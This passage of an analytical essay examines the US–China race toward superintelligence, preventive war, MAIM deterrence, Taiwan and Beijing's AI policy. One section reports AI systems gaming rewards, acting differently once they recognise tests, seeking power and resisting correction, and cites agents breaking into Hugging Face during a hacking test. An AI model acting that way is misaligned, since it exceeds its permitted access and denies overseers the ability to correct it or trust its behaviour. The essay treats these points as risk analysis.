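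Ding grants that AI could differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development and spread, but he addresses this only briefly. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked. Ding infers that a whole economy or army would need much longer to adjust. A reader of ChinAI objected that he was not taking seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a short time. The objection has some merit, since the three engineers reorganised their work quickly enough to finish a product.

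Ding's case is stronger on forecasts. He jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away", and Anthropic's 2026 paper looks ahead to 2028, a year or two later than Amodei's earlier forecast.

Narayanan has addressed the gains of 2026 more closely. In a July lecture, which he published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. This condition matters because those who expect a decisive strategic advantage also expect AI to take over most AI research.

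In September Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. Its chart still showed 0% at the highest level of automation. Narayanan replied that delegating more tasks to AI does not necessarily produce faster progress. He wrote that many software teams had begun writing nearly all their code with AI over the previous year, but released products only moderately faster and with unclear benefits to users. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to hand over. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will have similar ideas.

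Narayanan's group had tested AI agents on open-ended research that summer. The agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results. Narayanan does not base his argument on this test, because he thinks AI could soon overcome such limitations.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI helps improve AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model, a loop just strong enough to sustain itself would turn each 10% improvement into another 10% improvement. A loop five to ten times weaker would add only 1 or 2%, and the effect would soon fade. Naam admits that he could be wrong, as forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He also expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology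 has, so his estimate supports a slow shift in power only if adoption is slow.

### What would count for and against the view

Neither disappointing nor impressive models would settle whether the sceptics are right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, suggested that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Better tests are what happens after a model is built and whether AI research itself accelerates. On the second, Import AI (2026) describes a paper from researchers at the University of Oxford and the research organisation GovAI that proposes 14 ways to measure how far AI companies have automated their research and how well they oversee it.

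| What to watch | Would support the slow view | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Labs automate most tasks, but models improve at about the same pace | Models improve much faster as people do less of the work |
| The economy | Firms reorganise over many years and productivity rises gradually | Productivity jumps across many industries within two or three years |
| Weapons production | Output still depends on building plants and training workers | Automated plants multiply output within a year or two |
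| Armed forces | Ordinary units wait years for new AI capabilities | Ordinary units use them within months, and they work in realistic exercises |

The last row is the most directly relevant to Taiwan and will be the hardest for outsiders to check. Armed forces readily display new equipment but seldom publish how often it fails in exercises.

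## The view that the race itself is the greater danger

Governments find it nearly as hard as outsiders do to judge how good a rival's AI is, and critics of the race to superintelligence think this is part of why the race is dangerous. Many of them take Aschenbrenner's forecast of very rapid progress seriously but draw the opposite conclusion from it. They argue that if superintelligence might let one country dominate the rest, every country has a reason to cut corners to get there first and to attack a rival that is close to building it.

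In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States makes an all-out effort, it could lose the race, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of its AI.

### The triple risk

At most one country can win the race, and Rendall and colleagues see no guarantee that it would be the United States. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way.

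A race could also lead to war by leaving people less time to think in a crisis. As armed forces automate, governments may be tempted to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership. Several governments have since promised that people will stay in charge, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep that promise, especially a weak one that was losing ground.

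Rivals could also misjudge each other. Governments can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are unreliable. One side might also have secretly hacked the other's command systems before a crisis began. Two governments could then go to war, each expecting to win.

Losing control of the AI would be a new kind of danger. Developers train AI systems partly through rewards, but these only approximate what developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Developers can see what a system does but know much less about why. A system that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently in use, particularly because the most advanced systems can often recognise tests.

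Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems knowingly break rules to gain reward. One incident they cite is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

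A superintelligent system could do enormous harm without being hostile. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve if the system is switched off, so a system with slightly wrong goals could have reason to gather power and resist correction. Stephen Hawking compared people in this situation to ants living where an engineer, who has nothing against ants, plans to build a dam.

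The likelihood of this is still disputed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, whether or not it was superintelligent. This shows that the worry is common among experts, but the survey measured opinions about systems that did not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore such a large potential loss, even if it is improbable.

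### How racing adds to the danger

Critics of the race have to show that racing makes superintelligence more dangerous, not only that superintelligence is dangerous. If it were equally dangerous however slowly people built it, building it first might still be better than building it second.

People who hold this view argue that a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. They also argue that it encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and discourages American and Chinese researchers from working together. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI becomes more capable.

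The danger also grows with the number of competitors. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one releases such a system is about 41%. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

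Leaders might understand all this and still race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to describe a "suicide region", in which countries race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. For example, a country might value winning at −10, because of the chance of catastrophe, and coming second at −30. It would be better off if nobody raced, but it will race if it expects its rival to.

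In that example, each country would prefer to stay out of the race if it were sure that the other would too. If leaders thought that winning was worth +10, they would want to race whatever the other side did. They would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by RAND's Lisa Abraham and colleagues, applies this idea to the United States and China. According to RAND's newsletter, each could rush ahead for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, or both could decide that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first and cooperate on managing them. Convincing leaders that the risks are real could therefore change the kind of game they think they are in.

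It would not be enough by itself, because each side would also need to know what the other was doing. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that this is difficult because military and civilian AI often work the same way. Inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would therefore need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose instead an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military systems recognisable by enforcing standards such as distinct hardware or watermarks.

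### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A preventive war is one that a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are puzzling because war harms both sides, so there should usually be some deal that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon offered an explanation known as the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger may promise to be generous, but it cannot bind itself to keep the promise once it has the power to break it. Patell and Guest credit Robert Powell with a classic 2006 demonstration that a shift in power can cause war in this way even when both sides have complete information.

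In a simple example, two states are bargaining over a prize worth 1, and one fears that its rival is about to pull ahead. If that state fights today, it has a 50% chance of winning the prize for good, but it loses 0.2 by fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

If it chooses peace, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize for the time being. But the present counts for only a tenth of the total value, and the future counts for nine-tenths. In the future, the rival will concede only what the state could get by fighting, which is 0.3 if the balance of power stays the same and 0 if it shifts. If q is the probability of a shift, peace is worth at most:

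0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.37 − 0.27q

If the chance of decline, q, exceeds about 0.26, the state would choose to fight even if its rival conceded everything it could today.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Any one of the changes below is enough to make war no longer a better option than peace, even if the shift in power is certain.

| Change to the example | What might cause it | Value of war | Lowest value of the best peace offer |
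|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs 0.4 instead of 0.2 | Both sides have nuclear weapons | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The present counts for 0.3 of the total instead of 0.1 | AI shifts power slowly | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The weaker state could still get 0.25 after the shift | Its nuclear deterrent survives | 0.3 | 0.325 |

A state that falls behind has much less reason to attack if the sceptics are right that armies take decades to absorb AI, or if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive it. But its leaders have to believe this. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers think AI can do, whether or not they are right. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared such an AI was coming might still attack.

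### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which the development of AGI could lead to preventive war. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The study's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings.

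In a passage quoted by Import AI, the study identifies four factors that affect a government's decision whether to attack: the kind of power shift its leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the country would lose by attacking, and whether the leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to have it will stay ahead.

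A state would probably be more tempted to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A state without AGI would have to act without knowing how close its rival was or how powerful the finished system would be, and a successful raid might only delay the programme. A state that already had AGI would know what it was trying to protect. It might also have better means of attacking, and its rival would not yet have AGI to respond with.

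This implies that if the United States had the first AGI, an American attack on China's AI programme would be more likely than a Chinese attack meant to stop America's, though both would still be improbable. Aschenbrenner worries that rivals might attack before the United States has secured its lead, but having a lead could also tempt the United States to attack.

Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that preventive war is likely. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres to prevent seemingly harmless research would be an extraordinary step. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. They also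 expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, partly because so many of the world's advanced chips are made there.

China's leaders would probably see such an advance coming. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), assumes that China can track technical progress inside American AI projects because American security is too weak to prevent it. IAPS also points out that more of China's influential figures than America's seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes an early attack less likely, but it could also mean that Beijing changes its mind suddenly, with little time left to respond except by force.

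RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on preventive action, points out that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size.

RAND has tried to observe how people respond to such pressures in its "Day After AGI" exercises, in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an AI crisis and asks what it means for the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one scenario in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Mueller's point about perceptions, although people in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences of an attack.

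In her own chapter of the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer, because she thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which neither side knows what the other has. In her view, reaching AGI sooner and more openly would end that uncertainty, and AGI might then help governments predict each other's behaviour. Her case depends more on openness than on speed. In the example above, a faster shift leaves less of the total value in the present, which makes war more attractive. Openness could reduce the chance of a mistaken attack, but countries that are racing have a strong reason to keep secrets.

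### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If fear of a rival's superintelligence could lead to an attack, one response is to make the threat of attack explicit and use it to deter anyone from trying to get too far ahead. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

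Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for superintelligence would sabotage the project, because it would expect to be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. It might begin by covertly degrading the rival's training runs and, if that failed, physically damage data centres. Because every state knows that the others would do the same, none makes the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors combine this threat with efforts to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and to stay competitive in AI. In the terms of the example, MAIM is meant to keep q low by preventing any state from getting far enough ahead to shift the balance.

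Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr summarises their objections and develops an alternative in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They think the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also think that intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. The threat might also encourage a country to hurry, since reaching superintelligence before an attack could enable it to prevent one.

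They worry most that both sides would study each other with near-paranoia and could mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Mazarr adds that MAIM gets the Cold War comparison backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM, by contrast, depends on a standing threat to strike first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in a later article, which Patell and Guest quote as saying that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is true, governments may choose sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. *Superintelligence Strategy* is partly worded as a prediction of this kind, and governments might engage in mutual sabotage even if the result would be unstable.

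*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers the prediction some support. It models the race as a series of games in which the two sides end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would produce the most growth. Adding risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and misaligned AI, can create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on the payoffs the model assumes, and it cannot show that leaders in Washington and Beijing actually have them.

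The RAND critics are more convincing on bombing than on hacking. A few covert attacks on training runs would take far fewer resources than a campaign against hundreds of sites, and the victim might blame an ordinary fault. But secret sabotage could slow a race without deterring anyone from taking part, because a threat has to be visible to deter. A country that does not know its project has been sabotaged will repair the damage and carry on. Mueller adds that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish attacks that it may be unable to trace.

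### Promising restraint

The United States could try to persuade its rivals that they have no need to attack. Patell and Guest use "trampling" to mean using advanced AI to threaten another country's survival, and they examine how the United States might promise never to do it. The United States would not necessarily have to slow its AI development. The aim would be to convince China that the United States would leave it alone even with overwhelming power.

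Like the promise that Aschenbrenner wanted to make to China, this one would be hard to believe, because the gains from breaking it could be so large. Making it in public might not help much, since American voters might not punish a president who broke his word to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. A show of goodwill today is also weak evidence of how a country would behave with far fewer constraints.

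Patell and Guest therefore look for promises that the United States would find difficult or impossible to break. They consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who can authorise military action. They also discuss more speculative mechanisms, which depend on technology that does not exist. Beijing would find some of these promises hard to check. It could read a published specification, for example, but might not believe that the American military's own models followed it.

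However, the promise does not have to be perfect. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States is about to get one, and a 60% chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy them. They would put the overall chance of disaster at 15%. If American promises reduced the last figure to 30%, their estimate would fall to 7.5%. Neither estimate would justify an attack in the example above, where war is the better choice only if the chance of disaster is over 26%. Reassurance would matter most in the years when their estimate was close to that threshold.

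### Surviving a rival's lead

Mazarr and two of his RAND colleagues would rely less on trust. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its advantages to take years to become useful. If so, there would be no single moment when one country gained absolute dominance, and no obvious moment for the other to strike. He worries more about an accumulation of separate threats, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm on their own.

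His strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would coordinate against dangers they share, such as biological terrorism.
- The United States would improve its intelligence about AI progress abroad and about early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind.
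- It would make its data centres, infrastructure and society harder to disable, and preserve its ability to retaliate.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, give it similar importance. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster however AI develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

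A country can build resilience without anyone else's agreement, but the effect on a rival depends on what is protected. If China knows that its nuclear deterrent and command systems will survive an American lead, it has less to fear from waiting, as in the last row of the table. Hardening American data centres could have the opposite effect for a time. Chinese leaders who still feared an American superintelligence would see that sabotage was about to become impossible, and might conclude that they had to act before the work was finished. Frelinger and Mueller's plan would be safest if China were making its deterrent more secure at the same time.

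### Would restraint give China the lead?

People who want the United States to stay ahead answer that a close race is the dangerous kind. If America slows down and China does not, they argue, China may get superintelligence first, and Americans would face the same risk of losing control with less influence over how anyone manages it. The United States would also have lost the lead that Aschenbrenner suggested it could "cash in" for safety.

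This is a serious objection to proposals that the United States stop alone. It applies much less to reassurance and resilience, because a country can do both while building AI as fast as before. Mazarr explicitly wants the United States to keep up. To the complaint that restraint would be a concession to America's adversaries, Patell and Guest reply that its purpose is to spare the United States a terrible war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win.

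Rendall and colleagues also question whether an American lead would bring the safety Aschenbrenner expects. His plan requires China not to start a preventive war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence, and then to accept American terms. It also requires the American government to use its lead to make superintelligence safe, but they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether it is properly aligned. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a would-be dictator in the United States. These objections weaken the case for trusting the United States with the lead, but they do not show that the world would be safer if China led.

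They would rather begin with cooperation on safety research, which does not require either country to give up its position. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Similarly, no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a method for keeping AI under control would be worth sharing as long as it did not also make the rival's AI much more powerful. That condition may be difficult to meet, because a system that reliably follows instructions is also more useful to a military.

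International limits on building superintelligence would go further and be much harder to maintain. Governments might refuse the monitoring that such limits need. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. An agreement could allow more time for safety research, but it probably could not last forever if it controlled only chips.

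Much of the disagreement depends on how people compare the danger of a Chinese lead with the danger of losing control of AI. Suppose that racing would reduce the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points and raise the chance of losing control by 10. Racing would then be worthwhile only if a world led by China were more than half as bad as one in which people had lost control of AI. Someone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction, and a Chinese lead to bring an unpleasant but temporary dictatorship, would not race. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, which would make the two outcomes closer in severity. Racing would also reduce the chance of a Chinese lead by much less than 20 points if China sped up in response to the American effort, and by more if China was already going as fast as it could.

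## How Beijing describes its aims

How much the United States could gain by racing depends partly on why China's leaders want AI. They say publicly that they want it for economic development, and they deny wanting to dominate anyone. They treat Taiwan as a separate, domestic matter.

### Taiwan and the use of force

Beijing last set out its Taiwan policy at length in an August 2022 white paper, *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era*. The paper offers Taiwan "one country, two systems", the formula used for Hong Kong, under which the island would keep its social system and a high degree of autonomy. It describes force as a last resort, directed at foreign interference and separatists. It drops a promise Beijing made in its 1993 and 2000 white papers not to send troops or officials to run the island after unification.

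China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 gives three conditions for using "non-peaceful means": Taiwan secedes, a major event occurs that would lead to its secession, or the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted". Taiwan can avoid the first by not declaring independence, but it has no sure way to avoid the third, because Beijing alone decides when peaceful means have run out. With a stronger PLA, Beijing would have less to lose by announcing that one of these conditions had been met.

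Xi raised both Taiwan and AI when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to the state news agency Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he said the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Xi presented AI as a safety problem for the two countries to manage together, and the account does not connect it with Taiwan.

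### Hegemony and military blocs

Chinese officials use "hegemony" for a powerful country's habit of imposing its will on others, and they usually mean the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government promised never to seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence. Foreign Minister Wang Yi similarly told an American delegation on 13 November 2026 that China is not the United States and will not become another one, according to *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026), a report by the Vietnamese state broadcaster VOV.

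China also opposes military blocs. Xi's Global Security Initiative of 2022 rejects "bloc confrontation" and the pursuit of one country's security at another's expense. China has only one treaty ally, North Korea, so the principle mostly disadvantages the United States. In 2014 Xi told a summit in Shanghai that alliances aimed at third parties do not help common security, and that Asians should look after the security of Asia. He did not demand that the United States end its alliances, but a region run on those principles would have little room for them.

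The promise not to expand does not protect Taiwan, because Beijing considers the island Chinese territory and would not regard conquering it as expansion. The promise means more for Japan or the Philippines, but they could not hold a much stronger China to what it said in 2019, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

### AI as a tool of development

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and public services. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also aims for China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The adoption targets are hard to interpret because a phone with a built-in assistant might count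 as a smart device.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 follows recommendations that the Party's Central Committee adopted in October 2025. The committee endorsed AI Plus and wanted China to take the "commanding heights" in industrial applications of AI. It also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other technologies for which China depends on other countries. The plan is close to what Ding's work on the diffusion of technology might recommend. It could still harm China's rivals, because Amodei, in his parity argument, also assumes that China would gain by using AI across its industry. The PLA also plans to use AI in what it calls intelligentized warfare.

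Abroad, China says that every country has a right to develop AI. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it called for AI to stay under human control and opposed "technological monopolies" and unilateral coercion, terms that in practice refer to American export controls. In July 2025 it followed this with an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

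These proposals also serve China's interests, though that does not make them insincere. Rules against technological monopolies would help it obtain chips. China also has many supporters at the UN, where more than 140 countries co-sponsored its 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

### The AI dialogue with the United States

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. They discussed it again in New York on 20 September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met for trade talks, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain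 close communication* (2026). The arrangement may suit Beijing because the same officials discuss AI safety and negotiate trade with the Americans.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) includes both agreements. The two sides' accounts are similar in substance but use different terms for the technology. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of AI. Chinese state media continued to use "AI". Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave superintelligence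 "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi spoke instead of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

In October Wang Yi went a little further, proposing that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). It is not obvious how two countries could do this while the UN remained the main forum.

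American officials have described more modest aims. On 10 November Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing but had to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. The dialogue would let them share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but he had nothing to announce, IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*.

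On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, one of the loopholes Anthropic had wanted it to close. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi and Trump still met three days later, and Xi again called for coordination on AI safety.

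Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. This may be the meeting's most significant result, but no written statement released after the talks included it, as VOA pointed out in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would go well beyond Xi's November 2024 agreement with Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text, nobody can say which decisions it covers or what counts as involvement. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

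The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from Taiwan's United Daily News group.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Beijing has publicly done little of what a government racing to AGI would probably do, such as set a date for reaching it, concentrate chips and money on the few laboratories most likely to succeed, and keep their results secret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which is much less ambitious. Two years later Xi told a Politburo study session that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The dated targets in AI Plus are all for adoption.

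State spending also doesn't look like a crash programme. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. That month OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years, about 60 times as much. The comparison overstates the gap, since the $500 billion was an ambition and the Chinese figure leaves out provincial governments, state banks and private companies. Alibaba alone promised 380 billion yuan over three years. Beijing has put far more into chips, with a fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The aim could be to end China's dependence on foreign suppliers, or the fund could be the first step towards AGI for a country that can't buy the chips it needs.

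Some Chinese laboratories are much more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company was aiming for AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was certain and only the first step toward superintelligence. By helping such companies for the sake of AI Plus, the state could end up with AGI even if that is not its aim. But DeepSeek has also published its leading models for anyone to download, which a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have good reason to forbid.

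Liang also said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This makes Beijing's priorities harder to interpret, because a government that wanted to race but lacked the chips might also concentrate on applications and chipmaking for now.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, argues that Washington has largely imagined the AI race. His *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) says that China's most advanced models are built by civilian companies that have "little or no links to China's military" and concentrate on civilian uses. He thinks officials in Beijing know of the American argument about a decisive strategic advantage but have probably not thought through what it implies.

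Triolo's claim about the companies is too sweeping. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, for helping to modernise the Chinese military, though the company disputed this. His judgement about Beijing is also out of date. Since he wrote, Xi has discussed AI with an American president who calls it superintelligence, and Chinese officials have had more than a year to think about what a decisive advantage would mean.

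Triolo warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. That risk would grow if Chinese leaders came to believe in a race to AGI. The American belief in a race could then lead to the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University argue that China is pursuing AGI by a different route. They studied Wuhan, which is putting AI into its industry, commerce and public administration, and argue that AI that learns from the real world in this way could lead to AGI. If they are right, high adoption targets are no evidence against an AGI programme, because adoption would be part of it. But any country that wanted the economic benefits of AI would do much the same, so the study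 is stronger evidence that this route exists than that Beijing chose it to reach AGI.

A more suspicious reading is that Beijing's caution is tactical. A country that is behind in AI loses little by calling for safety, shared rules and open access, and it gains if the leader slows down or sells it chips. China's objection to the chip rule, in the same week that Xi called for cooperation on safety, fits this reading, as does the PLA's interest in speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, a goal that is hard to combine with careful human control.

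The caution could still be sincere despite these facts. The Party has spent decades making sure that no other organisation in China can challenge it, so it would have its own reasons to fear a system that nobody could control. It could want both safety and chips, just as Amodei wants both to slow down and to stay ahead.

Public documents are good evidence of what Chinese officials have been ordered to do, because ministries and provinces need to know their targets and Beijing could not spread AI through the whole economy by secret instruction. But these documents reveal little about what a few leaders have decided in private. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, and he still disparaged it in public after his government secretly decided in January 1955 to build one.

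Cautious statements by Chinese leaders are weak evidence that China is not secretly racing to AGI, because leaders would probably make them either way. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer puts the chance of a secret race at 30%, and thinks Chinese leaders would be 95% likely to speak cautiously if they were not racing and perhaps 80% likely if they were. Hearing them speak cautiously should then lower the estimate only to about 27%. Looking for a large concentration of chips, money and researchers would be more informative. If a secret race had only a 30% chance of leaving no visible trace of that kind, a thorough search that found nothing should by itself lower the original 30% to about 11%.

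The first visible sign of a change in policy might be that China's best laboratories stopped releasing their models and their researchers stopped publishing. That would be a stronger warning than anything in a five-year plan. For example, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

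## Whether the United States should defend Taiwan and keep its alliances

American leaders have to decide what the United States would fight for, even if they never learn what China's leaders have decided in private. In late 2025 two think tanks, the Brookings Institution and RAND, began a series of workshops on Taiwan and commissioned five papers for it. Brookings' *Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality*, which sums up the series, reports that all five authors wanted to change American policy. Four wanted to keep deterring a Chinese attack, while the fifth, Jennifer Kavanagh, wanted the United States to rule out fighting for the island.

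### The case for defending Taiwan

Matt Turpin, a former China director at the National Security Council, wrote one of the four papers, *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*. He thinks the United States has vital interests in keeping the Indo-Pacific open and peaceful and in preventing any rival from dominating it, as Washington once prevented Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union from dominating Europe. He believes a Chinese conquest of Taiwan would threaten both interests, so he wants Washington to say openly that it is willing to fight.

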